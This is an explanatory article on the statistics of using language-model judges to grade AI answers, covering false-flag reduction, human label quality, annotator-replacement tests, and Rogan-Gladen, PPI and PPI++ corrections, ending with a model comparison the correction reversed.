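*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool dealt with this problem. The company uses 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a response that breaks off. Analysts read the flagged responses to decide whether to change the product. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

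The company chose a model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. For most evaluators, it also ran the same judge up to five times and flagged a response only if it failed every run.

The team ran the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The old version raised 4,002 flags, of which the team judged 24 to be correct. The new one raised 88, of which they judged 43 to be correct, so analysts have far fewer flags to read, and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

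The two precision figures aren't fully comparable. People checked all 88 of the new version's flags by hand, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the old version's 4,002. The new version found 19 more real failures than the old one, so either the old version missed at least that many or the rules dismissed some real failures. The team also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on other cases.

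The improvement is weak evidence about factual errors, because 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off responses. The number of flags from the factual-accuracy evaluator fell from about 48 to one.

### Why catching gross failures isn't enough

Raising fewer flags could also mean missing more failures. To check for this, the MagicSchool team tested the new version on 570 synthetic examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator, and it caught all of them.

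This shows that the evaluators still catch obvious failures, but not how many subtle ones they miss. The team kept an example only if people found the failure unambiguous and several language-model judges also recognised it. It dropped the borderline cases, which a judge is most likely to miss. The factual-accuracy evaluator caught all its examples before and after the changes, even though its flags on the other test cases fell by 98%. If it had become worse at finding subtle errors, these examples would not have revealed it.

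Failing a response only when every run fails it lowers the detection rate much more for subtle failures than for gross ones. Suppose a judge catches a gross failure on 99.9% of runs and a subtle one on 60%. If the runs are independent, all five of five runs will catch the gross failure 99.5% of the time and the subtle one 8% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to agree, so the actual loss would be smaller, but it would barely show up in a test with only gross failures.

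The samples for each evaluator are also small. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say their result doesn't measure the share of all failures caught. They accept the risk because the system only guides product decisions, while separate software screens what students see.

Finding the missed failures would require labelling some of the responses that passed. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, and all but 88 were passes. If 0.1% of those passes were wrong, the evaluators missed about 52 failures, more than the 43 they caught.

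### Collecting the labels

People should label a random sample of the data that the judge will grade, because a judge's error rates depend on the subject, the prompt and the kinds of mistake present. If factual errors are rare in that data, a random sample will contain very few. The remedy is to sample flagged and unflagged items separately and weight each group's results by its share of the data.

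The people labelling the items shouldn't see the judge's verdict. Someone who has just read a confident explanation of why an answer is wrong may accept the explanation without checking it.

At least two people should label each item independently, because one person's labels contain mistakes even on easy tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that people sorting small photographs into ten categories were right 94% of the time on average. If two people each mislabel 5% of items at random as correct or incorrect, they will disagree on about 9.5%. Having a third person with the same error rate settle those cases would leave about 0.7% of the labels wrong. This doesn't correct mistakes that all three make, for instance because the instructions are unclear.

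A study should also report how often its labellers agreed before they resolved their disagreements. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a kappa of 0.60 between judge and humans is poor or as high as the agreement among the humans themselves.

### What wrong labels do to the result

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be 95% accurate, because it will disagree with every wrong label. The effect on specificity can be much larger. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and people mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 190 answers as incorrect, but 95 of those are actually right. A perfect judge will reject only the other 95, so its specificity will appear to be 50%.

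To save effort, researchers sometimes recheck only the items where the judge and the label disagree. This corrects the label errors that count against the judge but misses those that count in its favour, where the judge and the label are both wrong.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and the human labels are wrong on 50, including 30 where the judge makes the same mistake. The judge and the labels disagree on 90 items, so the judge appears to be 91% accurate. An expert rechecks those 90 and finds that the judge was right on 20 of them, which raises its apparent accuracy to 93%. That is still higher than its true accuracy of 90%, because the expert didn't check the 30 shared mistakes, where the judge and the labels agreed.

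If the judge's mistakes were independent of the labellers', the two would share only about 5, and the rechecked figure would be 90.5%. But hard items tend to mislead both people and models. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well gives an estimate of how many mistakes they share. When the SimpleQA researchers checked their grader, they reread only the human answers it had rejected, so they could have missed shared mistakes.

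### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Even with good labels, someone still has to decide how accurate a judge must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with the people it would replace. The judge and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then leaves out each person in turn and compares, item by item, how well that person's label and the judge's label match those of the remaining people. The judge passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

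Calderon and colleagues suggest a generous allowance of 10 percentage points when the labellers are crowd workers and 20 when they are experts, because experts cost more. Suppose an expert matches the other experts at least as well as the judge does on 85% of items, and the judge matches them at least as well as the expert does on 75%. The judge is worse, but the 10-point gap is within the allowance for experts, so it can pass with enough items. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given the cost of experts, but it may be less accurate than they are.

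With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed the test on six of ten datasets. None of the six tested models passed it on the full set of MT-Bench labels.

A judge can also pass without distinguishing good answers from bad ones if nearly all the labels are the same. In one dataset, people rated summaries for consistency and gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed the check for consistency because it gave similarly high scores, although its ratings across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. They also warn that a judge can pass because the labellers were careless, which is another reason to report how well the labellers agreed.

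*AltRA-Test*, a successor to this test, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures agreement across the whole set. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best of up to five prompts. For the photographs, the true answers were known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

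Both tests compare a judge with human opinion, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge and the labellers share. *AltRA-Test* also requires reasonably good agreement between people, since even random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Because the outcome is only pass or fail, someone who wants to correct a raw score still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

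### Items with more than one defensible label

People can disagree about a label without either being wrong. If a question asks where someone was born and the answer names only the country, one careful person may call it correct and another incomplete. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that forcing each person to choose one label hides the fact that they may find both reasonable. Two such people may choose differently, and a majority vote then turns their choices into a single "true" label.

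*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes asking people to mark every label they consider reasonable, called a response set. This separates real uncertainty about an item from a rater's habit of choosing one way when in doubt. If people must instead pick a single label (forced choice), a judge that resolves doubtful cases differently from them will look inaccurate, even if all its verdicts are defensible. The paper's final version tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

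Most factual grading leaves less room for interpretation than tasks such as rating toxicity, so the loss may be smaller. But researchers still need a rule for ambiguous items, and they should set it before they see the judge's verdicts. Krumdick and colleagues set aside 14% of their answers as ambiguous. If a judge is right on 95% of the remaining 86%, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 82% to 96%, depending on how the researchers count the ambiguous answers.

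## From a judge's raw score to a corrected accuracy rate

A researcher can use a human-labelled sample to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, then use those estimates to correct the judge's raw score. Correction methods differ widely in their margins of error. The best-known one often gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

### How far off the raw score is

The answers a judge accepts are the right ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it misses. On average, then:

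raw score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

For the judge in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.60 and a true accuracy of 80%, this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. Subtracting the accuracy from the raw score gives the bias:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity) − accuracy × (1 − sensitivity)

The first part is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. If accuracy is low, there are many wrong answers to accept by mistake, so the raw score tends to be too high. If accuracy is high, there are many right answers to reject by mistake, so it tends to be too low. The two parts cancel when accuracy equals:

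crossing point = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, whose crossing point is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The table compares this judge with the running example and two judges from earlier sections.

| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | Crossing point | Raw score if accuracy is 50% | Raw score if accuracy is 90% |
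|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' example (0.90, 0.70) | 75% | 60% | 84% |
| Running example (0.95, 0.60) | 89% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-4o on fire-safety law (0.85, 0.97) | 17% | 44% | 77% |
| Lenient judge of programming feedback (0.96, 0.25) | 95% | 86% | 94% |

A strict judge therefore understates the accuracy of almost any system, and a lenient one overstates it.

How often the judge agrees with people isn't enough to predict the bias in its raw score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 90% agreement can have a raw score up to ten points too high or too low. In the running example, agreement is 88%. If all the judge's errors were wrong acceptances, its raw score would be 92%, and if they were all wrong rejections, it would be 68%.

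### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, since the share of people who test positive is not the share who have the disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It solves the raw-score equation for accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

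In the running example, this is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.80, the true accuracy.

The denominator is Youden's J, so the formula can't be used if J is 0. If J is small, the correction magnifies any error in its inputs. With a J of 0.55, a one-point chance error in the raw score moves the corrected rate by 1.8 points.

The correction can also produce impossible values. The judge in the example should accept 40% of answers if all of them are wrong and 95% if all are right. A raw score outside that range gives an accuracy below 0% or above 100%, which Lee and colleagues' code replaces with 0% or 100%. A score far outside the range suggests that the error rates don't fit the data.

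The same method works with more than two verdicts, such as SimpleQA's "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The researcher needs a table of how often the judge gives each verdict to each kind of answer. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 items into six grades and overused the middle ones. It put 312 items in a grade that should have had 250, and a correction based on 200 labelled items reduced that count to 265. The corrected counts varied more from run to run than the raw ones, because the researchers had to estimate many more error rates from the same 200 labels.

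### The margin of error

The corrected accuracy is uncertain because the researcher has a limited number of verdicts and has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − A)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + A² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

R is the raw score, n is the number of verdicts, A is the corrected accuracy, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. The labelled sample contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

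Suppose the judge in the running example grades 1,000 answers, and people label another 200 random answers that the judge also grades. About 160 of the 200 will be right and 40 wrong. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.000134 for the verdicts, 0.000240 for the specificity and 0.000190 for the sensitivity. Their sum divided by 0.55² is 0.00187, so the margin is ±8.5 points. The specificity term is the largest because it is estimated from only about 40 wrong answers. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would only reduce the margin to ±7.4 points.

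For a published interval, Lee and colleagues adjust the formula slightly, for instance by adding one success and one failure to each group of labels. Their code gives 71.1% to 88.4% for the running example. The adjustment matters most when a judge makes no errors of one kind in the labelled sample, because the unadjusted formula would then treat the judge's sensitivity or specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

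An interval computed from the raw score alone would be 84% ± 2.3 points, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals computed from the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the crossing point, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

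An interval that reflects the real uncertainty doesn't make the estimate more accurate. In the running example, the corrected score has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 4.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the raw score. The correction replaces a steady error in one direction with a random error of about the same size. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 epidemiology paper by Greiner showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected one. Fiedler recommends reporting J with any corrected score and warns against using one model's error rates to correct another's score.

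Real data show the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred each of six models. The raw scores ranked all six correctly in 86% of random splits of the data. After a correction based on a tenth of the labels, this fell to 46%, because the raw ranking was already good and the correction mostly added noise. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the correction raised the figure from 0% to 37%.

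*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 11.3 points between two conditions, based on an automatic scorer. The Rogan-Gladen correction reduced this to 3.2 points. The difference was 7.0 points when calculated from the labels of a language-model rater that had labelled every item, so by that standard the corrected figure was about as far off as the raw one.

### How many labels, and of which kind

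Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points long in one setting, where the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the number of verdicts is unlimited, the raw score is 30%, and half the labelled answers are right. This setting is unusually easy because the interval can extend only upwards. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 accepts 30% of answers when all of them are wrong, so a raw score of 30% gives a corrected accuracy of 0%.

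Their published formula also requires more labels than they report. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the interval is about 13 points wide, and getting it below 10 takes about 180 of each. If the same judge had a raw score of 70%, which corrects to 67%, getting the interval below 10 points would take about 550 labels in total.

A different mix of right and wrong answers can shorten the interval. If the judge's error rates are low, the best mix is approximately:

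m₀ / m₁ = (1/R − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

More labels should go to the kind of answer that the judge misgrades more often, and to the kind that is more common in the data. In the running example, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones should be 0.19 × 2.83, or 0.54, so 200 labels are best split into about 70 for wrong answers and 130 for right ones. This reduces the margin from ±8.5 to ±8.0 points. Since the error rates aren't yet known, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling ten answers of each kind to get rough estimates.

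The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone labels them. If 80% of the answers are right, finding 70 wrong ones means labelling about 350 random answers, and using all 350 would reduce the margin to ±6.9 points. The rule is more useful to a researcher who already has a set of wrong answers, such as planted errors. But planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones, which would make the measured specificity too high.

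*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much can depend on a few labels. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968).

With only three false alarms in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 10% of a large set of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 8% using the measured false-alarm rate of about 3%, but about 1% if the true rate were 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and drew new values for the sensitivity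 and specificity. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It ignores what they show directly, which is that about 80% of a random sample of the answers is right. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses this information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data such as predicted protein structures, building on older methods for correcting surveys. For a judge, the estimate is:

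PPI estimate = raw score − (share the judge accepts in the labelled sample − share that is right in the labelled sample)

The part in brackets, called the rectifier, measures the judge's bias directly, so the calculation doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge accepts 84% of the labelled answers but only 80% are right, the rectifier is 4 points, and a raw score of 84% becomes 80%.

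The variance also has a simple form:

variance = R(1 − R)/n + D/m

Here m is the number of labelled answers and D is the variance of the judge's error on one answer, where a wrong acceptance counts as 1, a wrong rejection as −1 and a correct verdict as 0. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 12% of answers and the bias is 4 points, so D is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184. With 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the margin is ±5.3 points.

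Using the human labels alone gives a variance of A(1 − A)/m, which is 0.16/200, and a margin of ±5.5. In this case PPI is hardly better, and with a worse judge it can do more harm than good. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by adding a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

PPI++ estimate = share that is right in the labelled sample + λ × (raw score − share the judge accepts in the labelled sample)

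This starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to check whether the labelled sample was typical. If the judge accepts more of the labelled answers than of the others, the labelled sample probably contains too many right answers, so the estimate moves down. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value is:

λ = covariance of verdicts and labels / [(1 + m/n) × variance of verdicts]

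For one judge and one set of answers, the covariance is A(1 − A) × J, so a judge with a J of 0 gets no weight. In the running example, λ is 0.088 / (1.2 × 0.1344), or about 0.55. The variance is then:

variance = [A(1 − A) − covariance² / ((1 + m/n) × variance of verdicts)] / m

This is (0.16 − 0.048) / 200, which gives a margin of ±4.6 points.

### Four estimates from the same data

A random sample rarely matches the full set exactly, so the methods usually give different estimates. Suppose the 200 labelled answers include 163 right ones, of which the judge accepts 155, and 37 wrong ones, of which it accepts 19. The raw score on the other 1,000 answers is 84%, and the true accuracy is still 80%. The table's margins and label counts come from the judge's true error rates, not from this sample.

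| Method | Estimate from this sample | Usual 95% margin | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 74.6% | ±8.5 | about 1,380 |
| Human labels alone | 81.5% | ±5.5 | about 250 |
| PPI | 78.5% | ±5.3 | about 230 |
| PPI++ | 80.0% | ±4.6 | about 170 |

The judge rejected only 18 of the 37 wrong answers, so its estimated specificity is 0.49 instead of 0.60. As a result, the Rogan-Gladen formula overestimates how many of the 1,000 answers the judge wrongly accepted, and corrects too far. It gives 74.6%, even though people found that 81.5% of a random sample was right. PPI++ comes closest here partly by luck, so another sample could favour a different method.

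The Rogan-Gladen method needs so many labels largely because 1,000 verdicts are too few for it. Even with unlimited verdicts, it would need about 440 labels, more than the 250 needed without a judge.

### A random labelled sample or a fixed one

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering holds generally. For right-or-wrong grading with large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has a variance no larger than PPI's, and no standard estimator can have a smaller one. The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being graded.

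The difference is greatest for weak judges. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and the researchers used 10% of the labels (41 to 49 per pair of models). The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 35 to 44 with PPI. With Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to show much about which model people preferred.

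Chen and colleagues don't compare these widths with those of intervals based on the human labels alone. By the usual formula, the labels alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than those from PPI++. With judges this weak and so few labels, adding the judges' verdicts brought no visible benefit.

Lee and colleagues, in the ICML 2026 version of their paper, reply that the labelled sample often isn't random. A team may label one set of answers and use it for months, or include many wrong answers to study the judge's mistakes. The share of right answers in the sample will then differ from the share in the new data, which will bias PPI.

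The bias can be large. Suppose a team labels 100 right and 100 wrong answers for the judge in the running example, then uses them to correct a raw score of 84% on data where the true accuracy is 80%. The judge accepts 67.5% of the 200 labelled answers, but only 50% of the 200 are right.

| Method | Estimate (true accuracy 80%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 80.0% |
| Human labels alone | 50.0% |
| PPI | 66.5% |
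| PPI++ | 58.6% |

PPI subtracts 17.5 points, the judge's bias on the labelled sample, where half the answers are wrong, but the judge's bias on the new data is only 4 points. PPI++ does worse because it gives more weight to the labelled sample's own accuracy of 50%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is right on average because it uses only the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers, which don't depend on how many of each there are.

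Both sides are right about the case they consider, and Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where the share of right answers differs between the labeled set and the answers being graded. PPI++ is the better choice for a researcher who can label a random sample of the answers being graded. The Rogan-Gladen correction is for labels that come from an older set, or from one deliberately balanced between right and wrong answers.

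Even then, the correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new data. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, but it will often fail when accuracy changes because the questions are harder. GPT-4o was much worse at grading finance questions it couldn't answer itself, so a harder set would probably lower both accuracy and the judge's specificity. If the specificity in the running example fell from 0.60 to 0.45 and accuracy stayed at 80%, the raw score would be 87%. Correcting it with the old error rates would lower it only to 85.5%.

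Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, correcting each group's score, and then averaging the results. This helps if the groups reflect what affects the judge's errors, but it leaves fewer labels for each estimate. Labeling a small random sample of the new data is a safer check, and the sample may be large enough for PPI++.

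### When a judge saves human labels

Since any correction needs human labels, a researcher could skip the judge and estimate accuracy from the labels directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction has a smaller variance than this. With a large random labelled sample and unlimited verdicts, the condition is:

[(1 − A) × Sp(1 − Sp) + A × Se(1 − Se)] / J² < A(1 − A)

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above a threshold that is lowest, at 85.4%, when exactly half the answers are right. The threshold rises to 89.0% at a true accuracy of 80% and to 95.8% at 95%. The judge in the running example fails the test, with 0.284 on the left side and 0.16 on the right.

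Lee and colleagues tested seven judges (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) on Chatbot Arena pairs involving Alpaca-13B, an early model. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Both tests measure preference, so their results are weak evidence about grading facts.

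PPI++ has no such threshold, because with the best λ and a reasonably large sample it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make a random labelled sample worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times its size, however many verdicts there are. The table applies the formulas to three judges, with 200 random labels and unlimited verdicts.

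| Judge and true accuracy | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | With PPI++, 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 80% | ±5.5 | ±7.4 | ±4.8 | ±4.4 | about 310 |
| GPT-4o on fire-safety law, 72% | ±6.2 | ±5.3 | ±4.5 | ±4.1 | about 470 |
| Lenient judge of programming feedback, 92.5% | ±3.7 | ±14.7 | ±4.2 | ±3.5 | about 210 |

GPT-4o's raw score on fire-safety law was ten points too low, but its verdicts are the most useful of the three judges' after correction. The lenient judge's raw score was only about two points off, but its verdicts are almost useless. For that judge, ordinary PPI is less precise than using the labels alone, and the Rogan-Gladen margin is four times as wide.

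Dorner and colleagues also prove a simpler rule. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model is right, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, so 200 labels are never worth more than 400. The rule covers the lenient judge, which agreed with people on about 91% of the comments, when 92.5% of all the comments were valid. It applies especially to new models that are better than the judge. In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain was almost always less than double, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

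The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it is with a good answer key. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 98% of short answers with a single right answer. If its two error rates were equal and it graded a model with 60% accuracy, each human label would be worth about 12 labels used without the judge. The raw score would also be within half a percentage point of the model's true accuracy, so the labels would mainly confirm that the judge was this accurate on the data being graded.

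### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

With few labels, an estimate of a judge's specificity can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by limiting the error rates to a plausible range.

The method starts from maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Without bounds on the error rates, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. When the judge's acceptance rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled answers, maximum likelihood can fit the difference by changing the estimated accuracy, the estimated error rates or both. The bounds limit how far the error rates can change.

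The bounds can come from outside knowledge, such as earlier tests of the same judge. In the version that Shen and colleagues tested, they come from the labelled sample, as ranges with a 75% chance of containing each rate. If the judge in the running example rejected 24 of 40 wrong answers and accepted 152 of 160 right ones, the bounds would be about 0.51 to 0.68 for specificity and about 0.92 to 0.96 for sensitivity. More labels make the ranges narrower.

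The researchers tested the method on two tasks that didn't involve grading facts: estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. When they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group, the reduction reached about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels. Because these are squared errors, the 9% and 30% reductions correspond to reductions of only about 5% and 16% in the typical error. A 5% reduction would turn a margin of ±4.6 points into ±4.4.

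The method gains precision by accepting some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the researcher fixes the error rates at assumed values. When labels are few, this estimate can be more accurate than an unrestricted one even if the assumed values are slightly wrong. But the bias remains as the data grow, so with enough labels the unrestricted estimate becomes more accurate. If 20% of the answers are wrong, a mistake in the assumed sensitivity shifts the estimate four times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed specificity, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

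Their analysis doesn't cover the version they tested, which uses the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the estimate. Bounds from outside knowledge would avoid this reuse and add new information, but they would need to be wide because a single judge's error rates can change a lot from one subject or prompt to another.

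## A comparison of two models that the correction reversed

Labelling a sample of every new model's answers is expensive, so a team that has measured a judge's error rates on one model may want to reuse them for others. The team can do this with the Rogan-Gladen correction if the judge is equally likely to accept a right answer from each model, and equally likely to reject a wrong one. In May 2026, Fiedler tested the correction when these rates differed between models. In one case, the less accurate model had the higher raw score, and the correction made its lead much larger.

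### Why a small mismatch becomes a large error

When a judge has the same error rates on both models, the raw difference is on average the true difference times J. The correction therefore divides the raw difference by J. This also magnifies any part of the raw difference that comes from the judge having different error rates on the two models.

Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. On model B's answers, the judge has the error rates of the running example, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. On model A's answers, its specificity is the same but its sensitivity is 0.90. The raw scores are 84% for B and 80% for A. Correcting both with B's error rates gives 80% for B and 72.7% for A, so the correction widens a false difference of 4 points to 7.3. If the judge's specificity were 0.25 on both models, J on model B would be 0.20 and the correction would widen the same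 4 points to 20.

Fiedler derives the general formula for the bias in A's corrected accuracy:

bias = [accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J

The accuracy is A's, the differences are A's rate minus B's, and J comes from B's answers.

Switching to PPI++ avoids the problem only if there are labels for each model's own answers. If the labels cover only one model's answers, the PPI++ estimate is right on average only when its weight λ equals 1/J, which makes the formula the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

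Dividing by a positive J also can't change which model is ahead. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, using the same correction for both models will keep that order and widen the gap.

### When correcting is worse than leaving the scores alone

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. One series varied the judge's overall quality but kept J 0.05 higher on the better model's answers. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, and they contained it less often as J fell.

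In the other series, J was 0.3 on the weaker model's answers and 0.3 or higher on the better model's. Even when J was the same for both, the raw difference averaged only 1.5 points. Once the two values of J were 0.3 apart, the shared correction was more biased than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels for each model had close to 95% coverage in both series.

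### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

For a test on real answers, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each question and a model's reasoning, but not its final answer or the answer key. They judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

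A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's labelled answers, as a team might if it were using Qwen and considering Gemma 3 as a replacement.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
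| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |

The next table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A negative number means Qwen appeared better.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
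| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. A team relying on that result would have confidently kept the weaker model. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the raw difference was −11.5 points and the shared correction changed it to −21.8. Measuring the error rates separately avoided the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to use.

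PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology excluded the true value. This probably happened because the labelled questions were, by chance, unrepresentative. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 got about 81% of the labelled biology questions right and Qwen 68%, a lead of nearly 13 points. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ estimates depend mostly on the labelled sample, so the sample's error carried over into them.

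The mathematics result is more worrying in one respect, because the judges' J barely revealed the problem. The intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind with both judges. With Mistral Large as the judge, it underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy by 7.3 points, and Fiedler attributes about 5.4 of those points to the mismatch in error rates.

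Raw scores can also give a correct comparison by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 a raw score of 72% and Qwen 70%, although the models were right only 33% and 31% of the time. It overestimated both by about 39 percentage points, so the difference between the raw scores was close to the true difference.

### Why a judge errs more often on one model's answers

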